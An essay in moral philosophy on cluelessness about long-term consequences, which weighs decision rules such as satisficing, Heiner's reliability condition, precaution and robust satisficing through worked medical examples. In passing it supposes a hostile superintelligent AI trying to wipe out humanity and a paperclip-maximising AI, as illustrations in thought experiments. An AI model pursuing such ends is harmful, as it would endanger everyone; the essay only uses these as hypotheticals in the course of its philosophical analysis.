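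The essay concedes most of this. It simulates a one-off choice between two acts, where one is exactly as good as the other is bad and the agent never learns the result. Over 200,000 simulated choices, an agent who followed her best guess averaged 0.001, the same as a coin toss. This had to happen because the code makes her guess independent of the truth. Anyone who thinks our guesses about the far future are slightly better than chance would dispute that assumption, so the simulation gives them no new reason to change their minds.

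According to dan.pandori, the remaining option is to prefer the policies from which we would learn the most, such as research and careful entry into unfamiliar fields. When a reader asked how this could help with the far future, where feedback may never come, dan.pandori suggested that people could practise on forecasts they will live to check. *Cluelessness* makes a related proposal to test whether such practice carries over. Researchers could try forecasting methods in fields where important new considerations turned up rarely and in fields where they turned up often, and see which methods still work as surprises become more frequent. This would give the methods a record, but only on forecasts that somebody could check.

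### Leaving the decision to successors

Later generations may know enough to make comparisons that we can't. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni describes someone who agrees that rough understanding can make acts incomparable but thinks that some cautious acts, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, avoid this problem. The doctor does something like this if she keeps her patient on the old treatment until the results of a large trial come out next year. She needs to know that the results will be informative, that she will be able to act on them, and that her patient can wait, but she doesn't need to predict the results.

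Each of these is harder to know about successors in the far future. A forum post, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, examines the idea that we should prevent human extinction because doing so leaves later people free to decide what to do. The idea requires those people to be more confident than we are about whether reducing extinction risk does more good than harm, and to be correct. It is easier to believe that they will be more confident than that they will be correct, since people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate. They would also have to care about the impartial good and have the power to act on what they know.

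Deferring to a better-informed judge can also conflict with incomparability, a problem that *Cluelessness* traces to the philosophers Caspar Hare and Christian Tarsney. Suppose a pharmacist tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed parcels gets the doctor's new drug and which gets the old treatment, then adds something worth 2 points to the left parcel. The doctor values the old treatment at 60, and the drug at 75 on one weighting and 54 on the other. The left parcel's expected value is therefore 69.5 against the right's 67.5 on the first weighting, and 59 against 57 on the second, so she prefers the left parcel and should choose it. But she knows that if she opened the parcels she would find them incomparable and have no preference, however the coin fell, because 2 points are too few to make either parcel better on both weightings.

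Some philosophers conclude that she should never have treated the drug and the old treatment as incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that a principle of deference doesn't tell her which treatment has the better expected consequences on her present evidence, so it can't justify preferring one. His reply doesn't remove the oddity, but it shows that someone who wants to leave a decision to successors needs a reason to think that doing so will have better consequences. The successors' greater knowledge is only part of such a reason.

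### Research as an act

Saving money and doing research are also acts with consequences nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni gives two examples. If an altruist saves money for better opportunities later, others may do the same and fail to fund an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good. If she spends her evenings looking for projects that withstand unawareness, the search may change which ideas come to mind later and lead her to a worse project than she would otherwise have chosen. He accepts that more knowledgeable successors might well find better things to do, but denies that we can weigh this benefit against the possible harms precisely enough to say that the research is worth doing for the sake of the impartial good.

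He expects these examples to seem like nitpicking, and they do for a doctor reading medical journals, because the possible harm to her patient is very small and the benefit is easy to see. The examples are more convincing when the benefit is speculative as well. If research is valuable mainly because it might one day change how civilisation develops, its unintended effects could come about through the same long chain of events, and nobody has shown that they would be smaller than the benefits.

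A comment from August 2026 in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a discussion thread, takes the opposite view. The commenter finds it absurd that an impartial altruist couldn't even decide whether it is better to be alive and learning, and asks what makes altruism special and whether an AI that cared only about making as many paperclips as possible would be unable to decide too. Staying alive to learn at least has a definite purpose for the paperclip maker, because it would be there to use the knowledge and would still want paperclips. An altruist who relies on successors can be less sure that they will be there to use the knowledge or that they will share the altruist's goals. The same worry would apply to the paperclip maker if it had to leave the work to machines whose goals might differ from its own.

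## The view that rules need less knowledge than optimising

The doctor who runs a trial, or waits for someone else's results, still hopes to find out which treatment is better. She could instead use a procedure that doesn't require knowing this. Defenders of rules argue that people who know little about the consequences of their acts should stop looking for the best act, because other ways of deciding require much less knowledge.

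### Ranking, settling and forbidding

| Procedure | What the agent needs to know | If an option is missing from her list | If an outcome is missing from her list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising: choose the best act | How every available act compares with the others | The act she picks may not be the best | Her ranking may be wrong |
| Satisficing: choose an act that is good enough | That one act reaches a set standard | Nothing changes | The act may fall short of the standard |
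| Prohibition: never do an act of a certain kind | Whether the act she is considering is of that kind | Nothing changes, as long as some act is permitted | She can still apply the rule, but it may be a bad rule |

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people with limited time and knowledge choose. Suppose the doctor wants a treatment worth at least 55 to her patient. The old treatment is worth 60, so she can choose it without estimating the value of the new drug. She would still be right that the old treatment was good enough if someone later invented one worth 90, but she would be wrong if the old treatment had a serious side effect that nobody had thought of. Satisficing therefore works best when the agent knows at least one option very well.

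She also needs a standard, which for one patient might be that he can work and is free of pain. For the impartial good, it is hard to say what total would be enough. An act with an expected value between −40 and 45 doesn't reliably reach any standard above −40.

To follow the rule against giving experimental drugs without consent, a doctor needs to know whether the drug is experimental and whether the patient has agreed. She can apply the rule even to a drug invented yesterday. Unawareness can still cause trouble, because the people who wrote the rule may never have considered, for example, whether a familiar drug at ten times the usual dose counts as experimental. And if the rule permits several treatments, she needs some other way to choose among them.

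### When a ban does better than judgement

The economist Ronald Heiner argued in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983) that ignorance can also make a rule more beneficial. He dropped standard decision theory's assumption, explained in Araki's *Reliability of Decision Making* (1990), that an agent can fully interpret whatever information she receives and always choose the best response. If a problem is difficult enough relative to the agent's competence, she may do better by never using certain acts, including some that would occasionally help.

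Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out Heiner's test for whether an agent should allow herself an act. It uses five quantities:

- π is the probability that an occasion is a right one for the act.
- r is the probability that she uses the act when the occasion is right.
- w is the probability that she uses it when the occasion is wrong.
- g is the gain from using it on a right occasion.
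- ℓ is the loss from using it on a wrong one.

She should allow herself the act only if it gains more than it loses on average:

π × r × g − (1 − π) × w × ℓ > 0

Rearranging this gives Heiner's reliability condition:

r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (ℓ/g)

The left side is the agent's reliability ratio, which measures how well she tells right occasions from wrong ones. The right side is the tolerance limit, the lowest ratio at which the act does more good than harm.

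Suppose an unapproved drug would help 5 patients in 100 by 20 points each and harm the other 95 by 60 points each. A doctor with good judgment prescribes it to 90 per cent of the patients it would help and to only 5 per cent of those it would harm. Her reliability ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which is below the tolerance limit of (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (60 ÷ 20) = 57. Among 100 patients, her prescriptions gain 4.5 × 20 = 90 points and lose 4.75 × 60 = 285, a net loss of 195 that a flat ban would avoid. The following table keeps her skill the same and changes only the share of patients the drug would help.

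| Share of patients the drug would help | Tolerance limit | Net result of her judgement per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | +750 |
| 20% | 12 | +120 |
| 10% | 27 | −90 |
| 5% | 57 | −195 |
| 1% | 297 | −279 |

A ban gives 0 in every row, so it becomes the better policy somewhere between 20 and 10 per cent. But at 5 per cent it denies the drug to the 4.5 patients she would have correctly chosen. Heiner claims only that the benefit they lose is smaller than the harm her mistakes would cause.

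The condition is closely related to DiGiovanni's record condition, because the doctor has to estimate her reliability from something, most obviously her past decisions. To pass the test at 5 per cent, she must give the drug to fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the patients it would harm. Judging 190 such patients without a mistake would only just support the claim that her error rate is that low, since a doctor with an error rate of 1.6 per cent has roughly a one in twenty chance of doing the same.

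Justifying the ban takes less evidence. Since r can't be greater than 1, the doctor fails the test whenever w is above 1 ÷ 57, or about 1.8 per cent. If she misjudged 5 of the last 100 unsuitable patients, she has a fairly good case for a ban. She doesn't need exact figures for the drug either, as long as she knows that it suits at most 5 per cent of patients and that a mistake does at least three times as much harm as a success does good. But a doctor with no record hasn't shown whether she passes or fails, so she would need a further reason to make a ban the default.

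Heiner also assumes that people become less reliable as their surroundings become more volatile, so that fewer acts pass the test. Langlois illustrates the result with a game, recast here as a choice of antibiotics. Three kinds of bacteria might be causing an infection. A drug aimed at the right kind is worth 3, a drug aimed at the wrong kind is worth 0, and a general antibiotic is worth 2 against any of them. If the doctor identifies the right kind 90 per cent of the time, the specialised drugs average 2.7, and she should prescribe the one for the kind she identifies. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, they average 1.8, and she should always prescribe the general antibiotic. She can follow that rule without identifying the bacteria, but she still has to know that the general drug works against all three kinds. It might do nothing against a fourth kind that nobody has discovered.

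But greater uncertainty doesn't always favour a rule. In a 1991 paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois showed that the result depends on how quickly people become less reliable as uncertainty grows. If their reliability falls quickly at first and then levels off, they may do best to switch from judgement to a rule, and then back to judgement when the situation becomes still less predictable. So to justify a ban, the doctor has to know something about how well she copes with uncertainty, not just that medicine is very uncertain.

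Some rules also help by making people easier to predict. Drivers can use either side of the road as long as they all use the same one, and then none of them has to guess which side the others will use. Similarly, a patient who knows that doctors never experiment without consent can go to hospital without wondering about each doctor's intentions.

### Precaution against bad surprises

Heiner's doctor knows what can go wrong and how often, but the precautionary principle also covers acts whose dangers nobody has fully established. A well-known version, adopted at a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, recommends precautions against threats to health or the environment even without scientific proof of cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that strong versions forbid everything, because every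 course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (published in 2013), defend the principle as a restraint on agents who have good inductive reason to think they have missed something. In their model, before an official decides whether to approve a project, he or she can order a study that would reveal an unsuspected hazard. We can illustrate the model with a chemical plant and invented figures.

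The plant brings benefits worth 10 points. The official believes it has a 0.2 probability of leaking, which would do 20 points of damage, so she values it at 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. It hasn't occurred to her that at 30 per cent of sites the groundwater would spread a leak and raise the damage to 200. At such a site the plant is worth 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30. A study costing 1 point would show whether her site is one of these.

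| Policy | Value as the official sees it | Value to someone who knows about the groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 6 | 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 30 = −4.8 |
| Study, then approve unless the study finds a new hazard | 5 | 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |

If the official maximises expected value, she approves the plant without a study. By her own figures the study would waste money, because she can't think of anything it might find. In her model, no restraint on maximising can raise the expected value, so she has a reason for precaution only if she believes the model leaves something out. She might believe this because earlier projects turned out badly for reasons nobody had considered.

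Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the principle excludes every policy open to unfavourable surprises if a secure policy, one that isn't open to surprises, is available. Here rejecting the plant is the secure policy, with a value of 0. The condition that a secure policy be available answers Sunstein, since the principle no longer applies when every option is open to surprises. But the strong form forbids even the study, because the official might pay for it and then have to reject the plant, ending up at −1.

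They therefore offer a modified form, which allows a risky policy if the agent can add a fallback that limits her loss, as the study does in our example. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong one if the probability of a bad surprise is below one half. In our example it does better as long as that probability, s, is below five-sixths, because studying first is worth 5 × (1 − s) − s, which is positive up to that point.

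The modified form can work even if the decision-maker isn't the one who learns about the hazard. Suppose a company receives the 10 points of benefit while its neighbours bear any damage. If the regulator approves plants by default, the company has no reason to pay for a study. If she rejects every plant that lacks one, the company does the study, because it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points from doing so and nothing otherwise. The regulator has then got the company to look for the hazard without having to think of it herself. This works only if the study can find the hazard, which is easier to arrange for groundwater than for effects that appear generations later.

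Grant and Quiggin call a rule "ecologically rational" if it does better than plain maximising from the point of view of someone who is aware of everything relevant. The strong form meets this standard exactly when plain maximising would have an expected value below 0. This result adds little to the definition, and Grant and Quiggin state it without proof because it follows immediately. The official can't check whether the condition holds because she doesn't have the full model. They say she may instead trust a rule because it has performed well in similar settings. So the defence of precaution also relies on a record, but it is the rule's record, and the official doesn't need to have predicted any particular surprise.

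They also describe when precaution is unnecessary. If an act resembles many earlier ones and people have a well-developed theory of how it works, their analysis of it may be complete enough for practical purposes. This condition closely resembles DiGiovanni's combination of understanding and past success, but the two views differ on what an agent should do when it isn't met. Grant and Quiggin would have her fall back on a secure policy, whereas DiGiovanni thinks an agent concerned with the impartial good may have no such policy. Refusing the plant keeps the local groundwater clean, but it may also change where people live and what other factories make, with effects on everyone born later. At that scale inaction can also have unforeseen effects, and the principle gives no guidance.

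### Irreversible ruin

Nassim Taleb, a risk theorist and former trader, and four co-authors argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) for a stricter ban on a narrower class of acts. They were concerned with ruin, which, unlike an ordinary loss, allows no recovery. Suppose each use of a technology carries a one in 1,000 chance of ruin. The probability of surviving n uses is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 1,000 uses and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. Each use may look worthwhile by itself, but a society that keeps accepting such risks will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

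Taleb and his co-authors would apply the ban only to harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem, and leave local harm to ordinary risk analysis. They class the risk from genetically modified crops as systemic and the risk from nuclear power as largely local, which many people dispute. An agent who follows the ban doesn't need a probability for each outcome, but she does need to know whether the harm could spread and whether anyone could stop it. This is a limited form of the understanding condition. Evidence of past success can't replace this knowledge, because a ruined society wouldn't be there to report its failure, and one that has survived so far may only have been lucky.

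The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If it starts at one in 1,000 and halves after every use, the chance of ever being ruined is about 0.2 per cent. The same mathematics applies to continued searching for an undiscovered action, which is sure to succeed only if the chances of discovery add up to infinity. The argument is therefore much stronger against a practice that people will repeat indefinitely at the same risk than against a single act.

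Refusing a technology can also increase the risk of ruin. If a disease destroyed existing crops, a ban on modified ones might make a worldwide famine more likely. Someone who takes both risks seriously has to compare them, and a rule against risking ruin provides no way to do so. The rule works best where refusing leaves people in a situation they have long lived with.

### Good enough in many futures

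Satisficing can also take account of uncertainty. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. They think people can deceive themselves by trying to maximise expected value when they know too little to estimate it.

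Suppose the doctor's best estimates are 75 for the new drug and 60 for the old treatment, and she trusts the estimate for the old treatment more. Each step worse than expected might lower the drug's value by 10 points and the old treatment's by 2.

| Standard she wants to reach | Steps the new drug can withstand | Steps the old treatment can withstand | More robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | Old treatment |
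| 55 | 2 | 2.5 | Old treatment |
| 58 | 1.7 | 1 | New drug |
| 70 | 0.5 | None | New drug |

A doctor who wants at least 50 should keep the old treatment, even though her best estimate favours the drug. If she wants at least 58, she should switch. The method gives her a reason for caution without requiring a probability for every outcome. But the choice depends on the standard she sets and on her belief that each step of error lowers the drug's result by 10 points and the old treatment's by 2. That belief would probably come from experience of how wrong such estimates tend to be.

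Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine robust satisficing as it appears in Robust Decision Making, a set of tools that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation for long-term policy. One of two challenges they discuss is that the method may seem plausible only because people tacitly bring in probabilities, which it is supposed to do without. If one option succeeds in 900 of 1,000 imagined futures and its rival in 600, that is little reason to prefer the first if the 300 extra futures are all wildly improbable. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the futures, since she can turn one into ten by adding details.

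The other challenge is to explain why the agent should settle for an option that is good enough. She could care about robustness and still optimise, for example by choosing the option whose worst result is best. Mogensen and Thorstad consider motivations from decision theory and voting theory, and use them to choose among versions of the norm. We can picture the comparison with voting by treating each future as a voter who approves of every option that is good enough in that future, and choosing the option with the most approvals. This explains why a threshold might matter, but it counts each future equally, which again needs a justification.

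The tools may help with unawareness even if robust satisficing isn't the right norm. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how planners might use them for flood defences. The planners use a computer to test several walls against many possible futures, see where each wall fails, use the failures to think of new walls and revise the set of futures, and then repeat the process. They can discover options they had not considered, although the computer can only test a wall against futures someone has described to it.

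### Whether a rule has to track results

The main objection to all these rules is that anyone who adopts a rule for its results needs evidence that it produces them. DiGiovanni argues that an agent who uses rules of thumb must be able to explain why those rules should track total consequences, and the same applies to prohibitions. A doctor who bans unapproved drugs because she expects better results has compared the ban with judging each case.

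Defenders can reply that policies are easier to compare than individual acts. The doctor may not know what the drug will do to her next patient, or why it harmed the last one, and still know from a count of cases that doctors who follow the ban harm fewer people. I think this reply succeeds where somebody can count the results. Nobody can count the results for the impartial good, so every quantity in Heiner's condition is unknown, including which occasions were the right ones.

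Another reply is that a rule may contain knowledge that none of its followers can explain. Langlois notes that Heiner's argument relies on selection, in which people who allow themselves too many acts do worse and either lose their resources or copy more successful rivals. Similarly, a person a thousand years ago could trust her disgust at rotten meat without knowing about bacteria or evolution. Some people extend this reasoning to honesty and other cooperative instincts, which they expect to help humanity over the long run. DiGiovanni answers that such instincts developed under pressure to survive and cooperate in fairly small groups, and that success there is weak evidence about the whole future. Selection may even favour rules that benefit their followers at everyone else's expense.

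Another defence of rules appeals to simplicity. A prediction that takes one step, such as "if I don't poison him, he won't be poisoned", can go wrong in fewer ways than one that takes ten, so perhaps people should follow rules that rest on short arguments and ignore remote effects. DiGiovanni accepts that each remote effect is less probable but points out that there may be very many of them. Suppose an act has one direct effect worth 10 points, with a probability of 0.9, and 1,000 remote effects worth 10 points each, good or bad, each with a probability of 0.01. The direct effect contributes 9 points to the expected value, while the remote effects together could contribute anything from −100 to 100. An agent who ignores the remote effects therefore needs a reason to think they nearly cancel out.

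A more modest defence treats rules as practical methods and leaves open what makes an act right. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* takes this view of the rules by which engineers make structures several times stronger than they expect to need. An engineer who expects a load of 100 tonnes might design a bridge for 300. The margin protects against heavier lorries, weaker steel and causes of overloading she hasn't thought of, so she doesn't have to list them all. It won't help much if the wind twists the bridge apart. Engineers can trust such margins because they understand loads and have seen which bridges fell down, but nobody has comparable experience with the whole future.

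The doctor doesn't need evidence about total consequences if she has some other reason for her rule, such as her patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies.

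## Whether either condition is enough alone, and where the line falls

A doctor who does rely on consequences may have only one of the two kinds of support that DiGiovanni's summary describes, and each can fail in a different way. She may understand how a drug works before anyone has taken it, or know that it has helped thousands of patients without knowing how.

### Understanding without a record

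Suppose a pharmacologist works out from the chemistry of a new drug that the first dose has a one in a billion chance of killing a volunteer. Her figure depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a slip or leave out a reaction that nobody knows about. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have pointed out that the probability of harm then has two parts:

P(death) = P(argument sound) × P(death, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(death, if flawed)

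If one in 1,000 arguments of this kind is flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in 100 chance of death, the second part is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure she calculated. Calculating the first part to more decimal places won't help her, because it is already negligible.

A colleague could check the result by another method. If his argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the two flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed only one time in a million. But two chemists who learned from the same textbooks may both be unaware of the same reaction, so a check like this catches slips much better than it catches gaps in the chemists' shared knowledge.

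The pharmacologist also needs some basis for the figure of one in 1,000, and the obvious basis is how often arguments like hers have failed before. So she does have a record, but of a method of reasoning rather than of this drug. This is how understanding can justify doing something for the first time. An engineer can trust her calculations for a bridge longer than any before it because other people have tested the laws she uses on thousands of shorter ones.

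A correct understanding of how a treatment works can also mislead. Suppose 10 in 100 patients with a heart condition die within a year. A drug prevents 3 of those deaths, as its makers predicted, but causes 5 others through a mechanism they never considered, so deaths rise to 12 in 100. Everything the makers believed about the first mechanism is true, and knowing it in more detail would not reveal the second. A doctor is also unlikely to notice the harm, because among her first 50 patients she should expect 6 deaths instead of 5. A trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

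DiGiovanni has considered whether a good enough theory could replace a record altogether. *AMA* recounts that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether a theory of social and political change about as good as 20th-century economics would be enough to guide projects such as founding an AI safety movement. DiGiovanni said no, because making the far future go better is too unlike the projects such a theory would cover. When Ben West asked about a better-matched theory, DiGiovanni still suspected the answer was no, but found it hard to say without knowing what the theory would look like.

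He requires the theory to be simple enough to use. Something like the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, would not count, because nobody can calculate from it what a political movement will do. He thought very advanced AI might get round this difficulty, unless some of the necessary information, such as facts about parts of the universe that can't affect us, is permanently out of reach.

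### A record without understanding

If a treatment fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95 per cent upper bound the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The approximation is good from about 30 trials onwards.

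| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

After 100 successes the true failure rate may well be zero. The bound means only that a rate above 3 per cent would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Whether the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3 per cent also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who began by thinking every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would end up with almost the same limit and give the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing after n successes, which here is about 1 per cent.

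A few hundred trials are plenty for mild failures, but ruling out rare catastrophes can take impractically many. Eating lunch was worthwhile only if the risk of death was below about one in a million, and it takes three million lunches without a death to support that. Now suppose the new drug is 15 points better for each patient than the old treatment, but somebody wonders whether a dose could start something that kills all eight billion people alive, a loss of 100 points each. The drug is worth prescribing only if the chance of this is below 15 ÷ 800 billion, or about one in 53 billion. To establish that from the record alone, doctors would have to give about 160 billion doses without incident.

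No doctor waits for that, and she doesn't need to, because she knows that a drug more or less stays in the body of the person who takes it and can't spread to eight billion others. This lets her rule out the catastrophe, and she uses the record to judge the side effects. If the treatment were a live virus, she would lose that reassurance, and 1,000 healthy patients would do very little to restore it.

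The arithmetic also holds only if every failure is noticed. If only one failure in ten is noticed, the bound is ten times higher, so 1,000 apparent successes support a limit of 3 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent. The trials are not always independent either. Suppose the 1,000 patients took tablets from ten factory batches, and the danger is a fault that affects a whole batch. The doctor then has only ten trials, and up to a quarter of batches could be faulty.

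Changed conditions are a harder problem. Let c be the probability that the next case differs from the earlier ones in some way that matters, and f the chance of failure if it does:

P(next trial fails) = (1 − c) × p + c × f

Suppose c is 0.02 and f is 0.5, and take p to be as high as the record allows. After 100 clean trials the risk is 3.9 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 1.3 per cent. After a million it is still 1 per cent, because the last term doesn't depend on the length of the record.

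Bertrand Russell gives an extreme example, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. After 100 mornings, the rule puts an upper bound of 3 per cent on the risk of the next one. But if the man is fattening the chicken for the table, the risk rises from near zero to near certainty as the bird gains weight, so the risk is greatest when the record of safe mornings is longest. A chicken that knew why the man was feeding it would take its growing weight as a sign of danger.

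DiGiovanni allows people to extrapolate from past success if they have no particular reason to think the new case is different. The chicken met that standard, but it wouldn't have recognised such a reason if it had seen one. A doctor who doesn't know how a drug works is in a better position, because she knows in general that pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines can change what a drug does. So relying on a record seems to require enough understanding to tell which changes might matter, but much less than a full account of the mechanism.

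### Why medicine usually wants both

Philosophers of medicine have debated a similar pair of requirements. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that establishing that one thing causes another normally takes two kinds of evidence: statistical evidence that the effect is more common when the cause is present, and evidence that some mechanism connects them. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. Patients who take a drug may do better because they were healthier to begin with, and a plausible mechanism counts against that explanation. An opposing mechanism may cancel a real one, as with the heart drug above, and only statistics will show the net result.

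Critics such as Jeremy Howick object that the thesis is too demanding. If several large randomised trials show that a treatment works, doctors are right to use it, even if no one can say how it works. Randomisation already makes it unlikely that one group was healthier from the start, which is the main possibility that knowing the mechanism was supposed to rule out.

Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of what it is. A good trial can provide that evidence by itself, since it is hard to see how the drug could make a difference without some mechanism. This answers the critics but weakens the thesis, because if one well-run trial can meet both requirements, the thesis requires little more than such a trial.

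Neither side's position applies directly to DiGiovanni's conditions. He is asking when someone may trust an intuitive comparison, even of acts that no one has tried. His understanding condition also requires knowing how the mechanisms work, not just that they exist. Still, the debate suggests that a record of success can be enough alone when it comes from controlled trials on people like the next patient. Otherwise, by the arithmetic above, the doctor has to know something about mechanisms to judge whether the trials apply.

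### Where a comparison becomes arbitrary

Both kinds of support come in degrees, so there must be some point at which they are too weak. DiGiovanni's criterion is that a comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture. The doctor's earlier calculation shows how to apply it. She had split "the drug works" into full recovery, with weight w, and recovery followed by a later illness. The expected value of the drug is then

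0.7 × (100w + 50(1 − w)) + 0.3 × 40 = 47 + 35w

which is more than the old treatment's 60 only if w is above about 0.37. If her evidence excludes every weight below 0.5, she can prefer the drug. If it leaves everything from 0.2 to 0.8 open, her preference depends on which number she happens to pick.

The criterion doesn't measure how uncertain she is about what will happen. A bet that pays 100 points with a known probability of 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise has a very uncertain outcome but an expected value of exactly 20 points. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction in *AMA*, where he calls a verdict "robust" if it isn't sensitive to arbitrary choices about considerations nobody has conceived of.

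He describes the boundary between comparable and incomparable acts as principled, like the boundary between positive and negative expected value, but he concedes that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary. If the doctor can't say whether her evidence excludes weights below 0.36 or below 0.38, she can't say which side of the line she is on. This matters little when the lowest weight is clearly 0.6 or clearly 0.1. The criterion therefore settles clear cases and leaves a band of unclear ones, and whether it settles the case of the impartial good depends on how far that case lies from the band.

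Ngo objects that ordinary decisions have the same defects DiGiovanni describes. People have no precise model of the consequences and are unaware of some possibilities, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about these decisions. A competition entrant similarly wrote that trusting that his sandwich is safe and trusting his best guess about the impartial good both involve a leap he can't justify. DiGiovanni again answers that the difference is one of degree, but large enough to cross the line.

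A difference of degree could have this result. Suppose someone estimates that a project is three times as likely to do good as to do an equal amount of harm. She calculated each probability by multiplying several factors, each of which could be up to 1.2 times too high or too low.

| Factors in each estimate | Lowest ratio of good to harm | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 6.2 |
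| 3 | 1.005 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 18.6 |

With three factors the project is still barely better than nothing even if every error goes against it, but with four it may do more harm than good. The only difference between the third row and the fourth is that each of the two estimates gains one more mildly imprecise factor.

If the eight errors were independent, like coin tosses, they would be very unlikely to all point the same way, and the estimator could ignore the extremes. But by assuming independence, she would be claiming to know something about how her errors arise. That claim is plausible for a surveyor measuring a field and less so for someone estimating how AI policy will affect the next million years. Ngo's objection still establishes that DiGiovanni has to show how coarse the models are, not merely that they are coarse and leave out possibilities.

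*Unawareness as a computational constraint* would remove the line altogether. The essay treats unawareness as a shortage of computation. The agent has a current estimate of what her idealized self would conclude, and she revises it as she thinks further. The essay assumes that a rational agent can't predict which way these revisions will go. If the doctor expected more thought to raise her estimate from 75 to 80, she should say 80 now. On this view, unawareness is ordinary uncertainty, and exact probabilities are a natural way to represent it.

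The assumption is attractive for someone who already has a single estimate. But any number DiGiovanni's agent started from would be arbitrary. She also can't say which way her view will move, which is different from expecting the movements to average out at zero.

### Looking for the border case by case

If the line is vague, one can still start from a clear case and see how far the same judgment extends. *The Train to Arbitraryland* imagines a railway journey on which each station is a harder choice than the last. Beyond some unannounced border, preferences about the impartial good are no better justified than their opposites. The first station is the button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Later ones include stopping a hostile superintelligent AI from trying to do the same, stopping a group of bioengineers from releasing a pandemic meant to kill everyone, and preventing an American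 nuclear attack on Russia. The first station the essay marks as possibly relevant to real life is trying to persuade the American government to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously.

What changes along the way is mainly the chance that a failed attack would leave humanity better prepared. The essay compares this to forestry, where putting out every small fire can make later fires worse. Let s be the chance that an attempt kills everyone, r the later risk of extinction if someone prevents the attempt, and d the amount by which surviving it would lower that later risk. Prevention gives the lower total risk only if

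r < s + (1 − s) × (r − d), which means d < s × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − s)

With r at 20 per cent (all these figures are invented), the results are as follows.

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Preventing it increases the total risk if survival would lower the later risk by more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible |
| 10% | 8.9 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |

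As long as the attempt is more likely to succeed than humanity is to die out later anyway, preventing it is better whatever the survivors might learn. The superintelligent AI is probably such a case. For a nuclear attack with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the answer depends on whether the experience would make later extinction less likely by more than 0.8 points, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle that. (This counts only the risk of extinction. The people a nuclear war would kill are a very strong reason to prevent it, but they don't determine its effect on the whole future.)

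The essay uses the early stations only against the most radical reading of DiGiovanni's thesis, which covers every imaginable situation. It attributes to him the more limited view that hardly anyone alive today ever faces a situation where an impartial preference would be justified, and asks why the border should fall before every real choice. The essay's guide, Tony, always gets off well before the first realistic station but admits that she doesn't know where the border is.

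A commenter replied that the button example proves less than it seems to, because the description of the act already includes its long-term consequences. If the button only had a label warning of catastrophe, and the label might be wrong, the example would fail. The essay's author offered the hostile AI instead, where the outcome is likely but not given. The commenter granted that this might work, but thought it did so only because we seem to have some idea of the long-term result, which we lack in real life.

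This seems right as far as it goes. The early stations show that caring about the impartial good doesn't by itself make acts incomparable, which DiGiovanni accepts. To refute his conclusion, a critic needs one realistic pair of comparable acts. The most promising candidates are acts that share nearly all their unknown effects, like the coated and plain tablets, although in real life even a small difference between two acts may have large effects.

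### How far ahead the effects count

Where the line falls can also depend on how far into the future one counts effects. A commenter on DiGiovanni's second essay asked whether he thought it indeterminate, from an impartial point of view, whether torturing one's family and friends is worse than giving $100 to a charity for shrimp. DiGiovanni said yes, adding that conscience and other moral reasons still forbid the torture. The commenter then asked him to compare one minute of torturing someone with one minute of listening to music, ignoring everything afterwards. DiGiovanni was very confident that the music is better. His two answers raise the question of how many years of later effects must be counted before the comparison becomes indeterminate.

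His answer was to model the possible consequences up to some time T, see how precise the values can be without arbitrary choices, and find the T at which the acts become incomparable. Nobody could do this in practice, but he thinks we can tell without knowing the exact date that the acts are incomparable by the time T includes the whole future.

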